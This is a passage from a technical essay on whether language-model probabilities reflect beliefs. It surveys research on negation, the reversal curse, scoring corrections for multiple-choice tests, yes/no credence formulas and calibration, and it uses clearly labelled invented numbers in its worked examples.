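Word frequency complicates the interpretation. Unlike the pairs with swapped nouns, these pairs end in different words, and one may be more common than the other. Michaelov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the English results that included the frequency, relatedness and typicality of both words. Each had an effect after accounting for the others, so frequency alone doesn't explain the effect of relatedness. But frequency explained more of the results than either relatedness or typicality, and the researchers call it a possible confound that needs further study.

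An impossible sentence might also have a sensible reading. "The medication" could be the start of "the medication company", and a writer could credit a drug with a discovery as a figure of speech. Michaelov and colleagues ended each sentence with a full stop to discourage the longer reading. The English sentences came from an earlier experiment designed to avoid figurative readings, and its participants rated the impossible ones significantly less plausible than the possible ones. A few pairs may still be ambiguous, but this is unlikely to explain results as low as 17%.

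### What "not" does to the comparison

Results about plausibility do not show whether true statements get higher log-probabilities than false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of simple true and false statements, mainly to train probes. For four of the sets, they also reported the correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave each statement.

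| Form of the statement | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
|---|---|
| "The city of [city] is in [country]." | 0.85 |
| "The city of [city] is not in [country]." | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." | 0.95 |
| "The Spanish word '[word]' does not mean '[English word]'." | −0.89 |

Without "not", the more probable statements were mostly the true ones. With "not", they were mostly false.

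"The city of Paris is not in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Japan" differ only in the country, so their relative probability depends on which country is more probable after "The city of Paris is not in". LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country there, which makes the false sentence more probable than the true one. One reason is that "Paris" and "France" appear together so often that mentioning one makes the other more likely. The effect of "not" has to outweigh this association for the true sentence to get the higher probability.

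The number of possible completions matters too. Without "not", only France makes the sentence true. With "not", only France makes it false, and the other countries, about 190 of them, have to share the probability of a true completion. The following numbers are invented and cover only the names of countries:

| | France | Japan, or any other country | All countries except France |
|---|---|---|---|
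| "The city of Paris is in" | 0.905 | 0.0005 | 0.095 |
| "The city of Paris is not in" | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 |

This imaginary model responds strongly to "not". The total probability of a true completion is 0.76, and the odds of France against Japan have fallen from 1,810:1 to 60:1. The false sentence still gets a higher probability than the true one, because the comparison is between France and Japan alone, not between France and all the other countries together.

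People's writing habits make the problem worse. Hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Japan, because hardly anyone thinks it is. But someone might well write that Paris is not in France when explaining that they mean Paris, Texas. The true statement therefore has a very low mention rate.

Together, these influences make the log-probability depend mainly on whether the city and the country match. A matching pair makes the sentence true, but adding "not" makes it false, so the correlation between log-probability and truth changes sign.

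Other models have the same problem as LLaMA-2. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation. Larger models were no better or even worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, accuracy also changed dramatically when the negation was a prefix, such as "un-", instead of the word "not". The meaning was the same, so the models were responding to the form of the negation.

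More recent models still have difficulty with negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the probabilities of two answers after an ordinary prompt and after its negation, which makes the other answer correct. Most models were almost perfect on the ordinary prompts, and all were significantly worse on the negated ones. Still, the negation shifted the ratio between the two probabilities in a consistent direction. The models had learned to respond to negation, but often too weakly to make the right answer more probable, so a test that records only the more probable answer would miss this response.

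Generated answers show a similar weakness. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent open and closed models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the answer to the question without "not", such as "Madrid". Again, there is one wrong answer and a vast number of right ones. Yoon and colleagues also found parts of the models that make this wrong answer less probable and another of the same kind, such as "Paris", more probable. When this mechanism is too weak, the wrong answer remains the most probable.

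### Facts learned in one direction

Reversing a sentence can leave its claim unchanged, as in "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is Uriah Hawthorne." In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts like this in one order and tested them in the other. The researchers invented the people and works, so the models could not have learned about them anywhere else.

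For each order, they wrote 30 facts in 30 different wordings and fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on them. When the description came first in training, the largest model named the right person in 96.7% of tests that gave the description, but produced the right description in only 0.1% of tests that gave the name. A model trained with the name first scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse.

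A model that answers wrongly may still have learned something, because the correct name could have become much more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues checked this for facts the model had learned with the name before the description. They gave the model each description in ten different prompts, averaged the log-probability of the correct name, and compared it with the average for a randomly chosen wrong name. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs for each.

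None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one. The random name was slightly more probable on average in 11 of the 12 runs, but this isn't evidence of an opposite effect, because all the runs used the same 30 facts.

When the question gave the name of the composer of Abyssal Melodies, the largest model could often supply the description. A researcher who asked only "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?" and compared log-probabilities would miss this and conclude that the model had learned nothing about the composer. A tie between the right and the wrong answer therefore shows only that the model cannot retrieve the fact from that prompt. The models can reverse a sentence when the original is in the prompt, so the problem is not a general inability to reverse sentences.

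Berglund and colleagues suggest that when the name comes first, each training step makes the description more probable after the name, probably by changing what the model associates with the name. The step doesn't require the model to predict the name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a matching result for a simplified model. After training on facts in only one direction, the correct answer to the reversed question scores exactly the same as every wrong answer, much like the ties in the log-probability test.

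The effect is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training text, and the company may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Llama-1 base models had no such training, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

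The same failure appears in newer models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B on facts stated in one order, and its accuracy was near zero when they tested it in the reverse order. They then trained a post-trained version of the model on each sentence preceded by a copy with some words blanked out. This raised reverse accuracy to 45.0% on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, but only to 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy went back to zero when the blanks never covered the word that the reversed question would ask for.

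Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. The activations for a fact and its reverse remained about as far apart as those for unrelated facts, which suggests that the models had stored the two statements as separate entries. The analysis would have missed a complicated link between the entries. But if the entries are separate, a model that answers correctly in both directions may still lack a single record of the fact.

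Most well-known facts appear in training text in both orders, which can hide the problem. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on both orders made accuracy almost equal in both directions. The experiments also indicate that the models had learned how the relations reverse, so the failure came from the order of the training text. The problem is most serious for obscure facts that people nearly always state in the same order.

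A reversed sentence must also follow from the original for the test to be fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, "Tom Cruise is an actor" does not imply that a given actor is Tom Cruise, so a model that gives his name a low probability after "This actor is called" has not made a mistake.

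### Which pairs are informative

Sentences with swapped nouns come close to an ideal minimal pair, and it is essential to compare scores within each pair. Kauf and colleagues also pooled the scores of all their sentences, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. People rated possible events 0.78 higher on average than impossible ones, but the models' scores differed by only 0.19. For likely and unlikely events, the difference was 0.38 for people and 0.06 for the models.

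The choice of words had a much larger effect on the models' scores. The scores for a sentence and its swapped version had a correlation between 0.57 and 0.95, so a sentence made of common words tended to score well in either version. The log-probability of a single sentence, or a comparison between sentences about different subjects, is therefore very weak evidence of plausibility.

When the sentences in a pair differ in one word, the two words should ideally be about equally common and equally related to the topic. Researchers can also use each word as the right answer in one sentence and the wrong answer in another, so that its overall frequency helps the model as often as it hurts. Scoring corrections are meant to remove the effects of word frequency and topic by calculation.

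Pairs in which truth conflicts with the other cues can be useful too. If a model gives "guest" a higher probability than "medication" as the discoverer of a cure, relatedness can't be the reason, because "medication" is more closely related to "cure". Success on such a pair is better evidence of knowledge than success on "doctor" and "stamp", where every cue favors "doctor". Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have the relevant knowledge but give it too little weight.

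A model that gives "Paris is in France" a higher probability than "Paris is in Japan" may have learned where Paris is, or only that "Paris" and "France" go together. Adding "not" separates these explanations. If the model also gives "Paris is not in Japan" a higher probability than "Paris is not in France", association alone cannot explain both results. If it doesn't, researchers should check how much "not" changed the odds before concluding that it had no effect. They should also test obscure facts in both directions.

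Even well-matched pairs are better evidence about a whole set of sentences than about any one of them. MPT-30B, the best of the five models in the 2023 study, gave the wrong sentence the higher probability in about one in six of the pairs with unlikely events. Some of the models' errors were on pairs that people also found hard to judge, such as whether an orderly is more likely to assist a dentist or the other way round. Other errors were on pairs with an obvious answer. For example, four of the five models gave "The trainee taught the craftsman" a higher probability than "The craftsman taught the trainee".

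## Can a corrected score remove the effects of wording?

Researchers can't always use well-matched pairs. The answers in a multiple-choice test often differ in length, in how common their words are, and in how many other ways they could be worded. To adjust for these differences, researchers divide an answer's log-probability by its length, subtract the log-probability the answer has without the question, or add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. Each adjustment reduces some effect of wording, but the result still describes what text is likely to come next.

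The choice of adjustment can determine which answer scores highest. Suppose a test asks a model "What makes a dropped ball fall?" and offers three answers. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability after the question | Per token | Log-probability after "Answer:" alone | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| air | 1 | **−4.0** | −4.0 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
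| the rotation of the Earth | 5 | −7.5 | **−1.5** | −11.5 | 4.0 |
| gravitation | 2 | −5.0 | −2.5 | −12.0 | **7.0** |

For the same model, the raw score is highest for "air", the average per token for "the rotation of the Earth", and the gain from the question for "gravitation".

### Dividing by length

Longer strings are usually less probable, so raw scores tend to favor short answers. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), for example, one answer was "moves", a single token, and another was "stays still", which takes three. The usual remedy is to average over the *n* tokens of the answer:

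$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces a model's knowledge back to its training data, uses this mean to measure how strongly the model favors an answer.

Averaging over tokens can overcorrect for length. An answer of two tokens with a total log-probability of −6 has an average of −3 per token. If a third token is certain to follow, adding it leaves the total at −6 but raises the average to −2. Long stock phrases get higher averages in this way, because their later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones. This is why "The rotation of the Earth" has the highest average in the table, although the model gives it a probability of only about 0.0006.

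The number of tokens also depends on how each model splits text. Biderman and colleagues note that dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store characters, avoids this dependence. Neither method is always better. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports that dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on two common tests, but dividing by tokens worked better for some of its trained models. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, dividing by bytes lowered most models' accuracy on one task.

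### Wordings that compete

Besides length, competition from other wordings can make a right answer score badly. In the gravity example, the model would probably answer "gravity", which is not on the list, and whatever probability goes to "gravity" is unavailable to "gravitation". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. In one of its examples, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the test replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability.

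Their correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability in a neutral context, usually the last few words of the prompt:

$$\text{score}(a)=\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(a\mid \text{neutral context})$$

This is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable one thing becomes given another. A rare wording has a low probability in both contexts, so its rarity largely cancels. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the correction was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the test sets. But even for the largest GPT-3, the best method depended on the test:

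| Test | Raw | Per token | Neutral context subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | **58.0%** |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | **77.2%** | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | **73.5%** | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the correction fails on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy because it subtracts a useful clue, the answer's probability without the question. Many wrong answers in HellaSwag are odd in themselves, so a model can reject them without considering the passage. Many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which tend to be probable even without the question.

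"Surface Form Competition" checked that competition explained the gains by reversing items from a test of cause and effect. Normally the model scores "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", and again after each alternative cause. Because the scored words are always the same, different wordings can't compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability of the cause from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 55 times less likely, but the reversed score stayed at about −12.

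The results for the whole test are less convincing. If competition were the main problem, reversing the items should help raw scoring about as much as the correction does. Reversal raised the raw score in only four of the eight models. The largest GPT-3's raw score was 85.2% on the original items and 83.6% on the reversed ones, while its corrected score on the original items was 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues think the original items are more naturally phrased, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the experiment doesn't show how often competition changes an answer.

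### When competition cannot matter

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, defined surface form competition as the probability that goes to unlisted wordings of the listed answers:

$$\text{SFC}=\sum_{a}\big[P(\text{any wording of }a\mid q)-P(a\mid q)\big]$$

Nobody can list every wording, but the total can't exceed the probability left over after counting the listed answers. This gives a simple test. If a₁ and a₂ are the two highest-scoring answers, competition cannot have changed the choice when

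$$1-\sum_{a}P(a\mid q)<P(a_1\mid q)-P(a_2\mid q)$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for that answer would be 0.45, which is still below 0.55.

In the gravity example, the three answers have a combined probability of 0.026, which leaves 0.974 for everything else. The gap between "air" and "gravitation" is only 0.012, so competition could have changed the choice. We can't tell from this condition whether it did, because the remaining probability might belong to replies such as "I don't know".

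Wiegreffe and colleagues tested models from 2020 to 2022 on three sets of questions. When the prompt didn't list the options, three base models met the condition on fewer than 8% of questions, even with eight solved examples. When the prompt listed lettered options and included eight examples, the same models met it on 78% to 99% of questions. Listing the options nearly eliminated competition as an explanation for their errors.

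Accuracy did not always improve when models put more probability on the listed answers. Among prompts with one solved example, OPT-30B and a smaller GPT-3 model were most accurate with the prompt that led them to put the least probability on those answers. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the rank correlation between this probability and accuracy was −0.84 for OPT-30B and 0.98 for the post-trained model text-davinci-003. Listing the options also changes the task, and some base models seem to have handled the new format badly, so the result doesn't prove that competition was harmless before the options were listed. But a model can learn which strings count as answers without getting better at choosing among them. On MMLU, showing models the options without the question raised the probability on those options from about 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed near chance.

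The neutral-context correction helped whenever the prompt omitted the options. When the prompt included them, the correction generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, both of which were post-trained.

### A likelihood in place of a belief

Higher accuracy wouldn't make the corrected score a better measure of belief. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(a)}=\frac{P(q\mid a)}{P(q)}$$

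P(q) is the same for every answer, so the correction ranks answers by P(q|a), the probability of the question given the answer. A believer would combine this likelihood with a prior, the probability of the answer before seeing the question, but the correction divides the prior out. As Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, an answer that fits many questions gets a lower score for that reason alone. The equation is approximate because a prompt like "Answer:" gives only a rough estimate of P(a).

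The earlier example of the office elevator shows both the benefit and the drawback. People are 50 times as likely to mention the elevator when it is broken as when it works. Suppose the text now mentions a repair van outside, which lowers the model's credence that the elevator works from 0.95 to 0.80 but doesn't change either mention rate.

| | "The elevator is working" | "The elevator is broken" |
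|---|---|---|
| Credence before the van | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Credence after the van | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability that someone says it, before | 0.00095 | 0.0025 |
| Probability that someone says it, after | 0.0008 | 0.01 |
| After divided by before | 0.84 | 4 |

The last row equals the ratio of the two credences, so the mention rates have canceled, which removes a bias that remained in the raw comparison. But "broken" gets the higher corrected score even though the model still gives "working" a credence of 0.80, because the score measures how much the van changed the credence. To recover the credence itself, we would have to multiply the score by the earlier credence of 0.95, which is the kind of quantity we were trying to measure.

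Losing the prior may do little harm on a multiple-choice test. Test writers choose the wrong answers and can make them sound as familiar as the right ones, so familiarity need not be a useful clue. Outside such tests, how likely something is to be true usually depends partly on how common it is.

### Comparisons on newer models

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compared raw log-probabilities with three corrected scores on 15 base models with up to 70 billion parameters. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length in characters worked best for every model on HellaSwag, while subtracting the answer's log-probability in a neutral context worked best for every model on OpenBookQA. *OLMES* therefore recommends choosing the correction separately for each test. This is sensible for comparing models, but a measure of a model's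 beliefs shouldn't need a new formula whenever the questions change.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, looked for scores that rise steadily during training, differ clearly from chance and rank models consistently. In 26 models with two billion parameters, dividing by the number of characters performed slightly better overall. The neutral-context correction won 66% of its comparisons on separation from chance, but only 18% on steady improvement. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, its win rate on separation from chance fell to 17%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the drop is consistent with Wiegreffe and colleagues' finding that the correction helps weaker models more.

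The rules can also select different answers to the same question. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, three rules selected the same option 58.0% of the time in one comparison and 63.4% in another.

A more direct test is to train models on the same information in different words. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, then tested each in its own language. On ARC-Easy, the English model with one billion parameters led by 5.3 percentage points with raw scores, 5.9 with scores divided by the number of characters, 8.0 with scores divided by the number of tokens, and 4.4 with the neutral-context score subtracted. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Part of the raw gap came from English words in the Spanish model's prompt. With Spanish prompts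 and five solved examples, the raw gap fell to 2.3 points.

### Adding up the wordings

If one meaning has many wordings, the natural solution is to add their probabilities:

$$P(\text{meaning }m\mid q)=\sum_{s\text{ means }m}P(s\mid q)$$

Suppose the model in the gravity example gives "gravity" a probability of 0.5 and "the Earth's gravity" 0.1. Adding the probability of "gravitation" brings the total to about 0.61, far above the 0.018 for "air". Unlike the neutral-context correction, the sum keeps the prior and is still a probability.

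Adding the probabilities of all the variants is easy when there are few of them. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds the probabilities of each response option with and without a leading space, which models treat as different tokens. Ordinary answers have too many wordings to list. Janeiro and colleagues had another model write up to five paraphrases of every option, and scored each option by its most probable wording. This reduced the gap from 2.3 points to 0.3. Adding the probabilities instead left a gap of 0.6, while averaging the log-probabilities increased it to 4.8, because one awkward paraphrase can lower an option's average.

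Paraphrasing the answers corrected for wording that had hurt the right answer in some questions and helped it in others. In a question about ecological relationships, the right answer, "parasite-host", had a log-probability of −4.2 and lost to "mutualism" at −3.6. Reworded as "parasitism", it rose to −0.5 and won. In another question, the right answer, "They slow down", scored −9.9 and beat "They speed up" at −12.5. Reworded as "Their speed decreases", it scored −8.2 and narrowly lost to "Their speed increases" at −8.1, so the model's original success had depended on the wording. For the English model, 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

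In four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, paraphrasing reduced the gap between English and Spanish by only 14% to 32%. Nobody had matched these models' training data across languages, so the rest of the gap may come from real differences in knowledge, wordings that the paraphrases missed, or both.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated the sum without listing any wordings. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across trivia and math questions, base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly. For instance, when about 70% of a model's answers agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Post-trained models were often overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning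 made calibration on math much worse.

This is the best evidence that a corrected probability can behave like a credence, but the explanation for it suggests a limit. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could predict its training text better by making those answers less probable. Training tends to remove such easily corrected errors. Here, "right" means matching the answer in the text. Answers to trivia and math questions are usually true, so matching the text is nearly the same as being correct.

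Many writers repeat the mistaken claim that humans use only 10% of their brains. Adding the probabilities of "10%", "ten percent" and "about a tenth" gives a better estimate of how often people give that answer, and training on the same text would make the model confident in that answer. Adding up wordings also doesn't correct for what people leave unsaid. In the original elevator example, "broken" would still be more probable than "working".

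## Does asking the model whether a claim is true give a better reading?

Even after correction, a claim's score depends on how often people make that claim. Another approach is to put the claim in a question and measure the probability of agreement. A researcher asks "Is the elevator working?" and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, instead of comparing "The elevator is working" with "The elevator is broken". The scored words are the same for every claim, so a claim can't score badly just because it is long or contains a rare word. How often people mention something also matters less, because people seldom remark on a working elevator but will say that it works if someone asks.

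Writing habits still have some influence, because people choose what to ask as well as what to state. They mostly ask whether an elevator is working when they suspect that it isn't. A model that predicts text well should therefore give "No" a higher probability than the share of broken elevators would justify. Sometimes this selection helps, because a writer who asks "Do humans use only 10% of their brains?" is probably about to debunk the claim, whereas a writer who states it usually believes it.

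### A credence from "yes" and "no"

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define credence. They start with the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim, and then correct it twice.

The first correction allows for other ways to agree, such as "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They add up the probabilities of all such replies to get as(p), the probability of assent, and do the same for denials to get ds(p), the probability of dissent. The second correction allows for replies that avoid the question, for instance by explaining that an AI can't address such issues. These replies take up probability without revealing anything about p, so the definition leaves them out:

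$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

In practice, researchers can count only the words "yes" and "no":

$$cr(p)\approx\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid \text{Is it the case that }p?)}{P(\text{yes}\mid \text{Is it the case that }p?)+P(\text{no}\mid \text{Is it the case that }p?)}$$

Hofweber and colleagues favor this definition because it works for any claim and uses only the model's next-token probabilities. They also find it natural that a model would be more likely to answer "yes" the more strongly it believes a claim. Researchers could instead force the model to answer "yes" or "no", but they would have to change either the model or its prompt.

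Hofweber and colleagues don't count hedged replies as assent or dissent. Although "I am quite sure that p" expresses agreement, they split it into the claim p and a comment on the speaker's certainty so that they can test whether a model that writes "I am certain" has a high credence. If writing that phrase raised the credence by definition, the test would be partly circular.

They acknowledge that the definition captures only "revealed belief", so it fails for a model that answers contrary to what it believes. They also acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. They regard that as a requirement of rationality, which a model might violate.

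### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street doubt that any formula of this kind works. Researchers need a rule to connect the probability a model gives a token with its credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and consider three, the last of which is essentially the formula above.

Their example is the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" Suppose a model gives the following probabilities to the start of its reply. The numbers are invented.

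| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other agreement, such as "Sure" or "Absolutely" | 0.12 |
| "No" | 0.10 |
| Other denials | 0.01 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| "Unsure" | 0.05 |
| Anything else, such as "triangle" | 0.10 |

The three principles give three different credences:

| Principle | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Additive: all agreement | 0.50 + 0.12 | 0.62 |
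| Normalised: agreement as a share of agreement and denial | 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.11) | 0.85 |

The simple principle fails because it counts "Yes" but not "Sure", which expresses the same attitude. The additive principle fixes this by adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative answers. But some probability also goes to words like "triangle", which neither affirm nor deny the claim. The denials add up to only 0.11, so the credences for and against the claim sum to 0.73 rather than 1.

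The normalised principle leaves out "triangle" because the word expresses no attitude toward the claim. But "Probably" and "Unsure" do express one. Keeling and Street argue that if "Yes" counts because of what it means, these words should too.

The objection matters most when a model mainly hedges. Suppose a model gives agreement a probability of 0.20, denial 0.02 and "Probably" 0.70. The normalised principle gives a credence of 0.91, even though "Probably" is by far the most likely reply. To include "Probably", a researcher has to decide how much confidence each reply expresses, which the model's probabilities don't show. If a plain yes counts as 1, "Probably" as 0.7 and a plain no as 0, the weighted average is 0.75. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence it expresses.

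Even if someone solved this problem, another would remain. "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" means the same as the original question, but models can assign different probabilities to the answers. Anyone who proposes a bridge principle that relies on one wording has to explain why that wording is the right one.

### Does an approximate measure need an exact principle?

A defender can reply that we attribute credences to people without an exact rule for converting what they say into what they believe. Keeling and Street themselves find it plausible that people tend to report a figure close to their actual credence, even if any single report is unreliable.

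Hedges may also make little difference when most of the probability is on plain answers. In the first Fight Club example, if "Unsure" means 0.5 and "Probably" means anything from 0.6 to 0.9, the weighted average lies between 0.80 and 0.84, close to the normalised 0.85. A researcher could report the formula's result with the probability of hedged replies, and distrust the result when that probability is high.

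Researchers can also vary the wording of the question. If ten versions give credences between 0.80 and 0.88, the choice of wording hardly matters. If they range from 0.3 to 0.9, the method doesn't work for that claim. Keeling and Street consider a similar remedy that combines the credences, but say it would need its own justification for why the result should reflect the model's credence.

This reply seems right to me about exactness, but it doesn't answer the harder part of the objection. Averaging reduces errors that vary from one wording to the next, but it can't remove a bias they all share, such as a tendency to agree. Researchers therefore need to check an approximate measure independently, which they can do by comparing the answers with the model's other probabilities or with the facts.

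### Asking about language

We can check a model's answers about grammar and word prediction against the probabilities it assigns to the text itself. For example, its predicted next word after "The keys to the cabinet" is the word with the highest probability. Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of words in that position with their probabilities after a question that quoted the same phrase and asked which word was most likely to come next. If asking a model revealed its predictions perfectly, the two sets would be identical.

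Four experiments tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words, judge sentences one at a time, and choose the better of two sentences. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking the model. The two methods agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word. When models could judge sentences at all, they did better if the question showed both sentences in a pair.

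These models are now old, and larger ones have reversed part of the result. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 pairs of sentences, using eight questions. The researchers ended each prompt with "My answer is" to reduce mismatches between the first token and the full answer. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters identified the grammatical sentence more accurately by direct comparison of the sentences' probabilities, while larger models did so more accurately when asked.

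The two methods still agreed only weakly despite the higher accuracy. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Since both methods were usually right, they must often have failed on different pairs.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than those of similar models, including models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's answers should match its own probabilities better if they draw on those probabilities. The researchers found no such advantage, and an experiment on word prediction gave the same result. The answers did contain information about language, but apparently the kind that any similar model would have.

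The grammar experiments are weaker evidence against asking a model about facts than against asking it about grammar. They used direct probabilities as the standard for what the model knows, but those probabilities are a poor standard for truth. A model that gives "Paris is not in France" a higher probability than "Paris is not in Japan" may still answer correctly when asked whether each statement is true. The disagreement between answers and probabilities does show that a "Yes" is not simply a report of the sentence's probability, so its accuracy has to be tested separately.

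### P(True) and calibration

The other check is calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used calibration as the main test of P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

When the researchers supplied the answers, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave probabilities close to how often the answers were correct, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The researchers used correct answers and randomly chosen wrong ones from a large collection of tests.

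Models had more difficulty judging their own answers, which makes sense because a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it rates most likely. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as computer programs.

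In another experiment, large models were well calibrated when they chose among lettered options, but their accuracy and calibration fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". To choose between George Washington and Michael Jackson as the first US president, a model only has to judge which is more likely, whereas choosing "none of the above" requires it to reject each of the other answers on its own merits. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a credence in a single claim, because good calibration when comparing answers doesn't show that a model can judge each one separately.

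### What post-training does to "yes"

Post-training can separate the probability of an answer from the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model answers many similar questions for which "Yes" is correct 70% of the time, and let *q* be the probability it gives to "Yes". Training on text rewards the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. Its average score is

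$$0.7\log q+0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is highest at q = 0.7. But if training gives one point for each correct answer, the average score is

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

which is highest at q = 1. A model trained in this way should always answer "Yes", even if something inside it still registers a 30% chance of being wrong. Real post-training usually stops short of this extreme, but it pushes in the same direction.

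Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed, not by the probability of "Yes". The base model was well calibrated. A version trained to predict the text of example conversations was also calibrated, though less well. A version trained further on which of two replies people prefer was significantly miscalibrated. How much post-training harms calibration therefore depends on what the training rewards.

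It may also be partly reversible. In 2022, the researchers at Anthropic found that models trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even or more extreme. A model computes a raw score *x* for each token, and the odds of "Yes" against "No" are

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}=e^{(x_{\text{Yes}}-x_{\text{No}})/T}$$

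Changing the temperature changes the model's apparent confidence but not its preferred answer. With odds of 5 to 1 at a temperature of 1, the yes-no formula gives a credence of 0.83. The same raw scores give 0.66 at a temperature of 2.5 and 0.96 at 0.5.

Keeling and Street suggest that if any temperature is right for measuring credences, it is the one used in training, typically 1. Choosing the temperature by calibration gave 2.5 for Anthropic's post-trained models. Both choices are reasonable, but they yield different credences for the same model.

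Base models avoid much of this trouble, but they may not have beliefs at all. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. A base model's internal states are defective only if they predict the training text badly, so by this standard they aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. Training that rewards truthful answers could change that. On this view, base models lack beliefs even though their probabilities behave most like credences. Post-trained models may have beliefs, but they are often less well calibrated. If the argument is right, calibration can't be what distinguishes models that have beliefs from models that don't.

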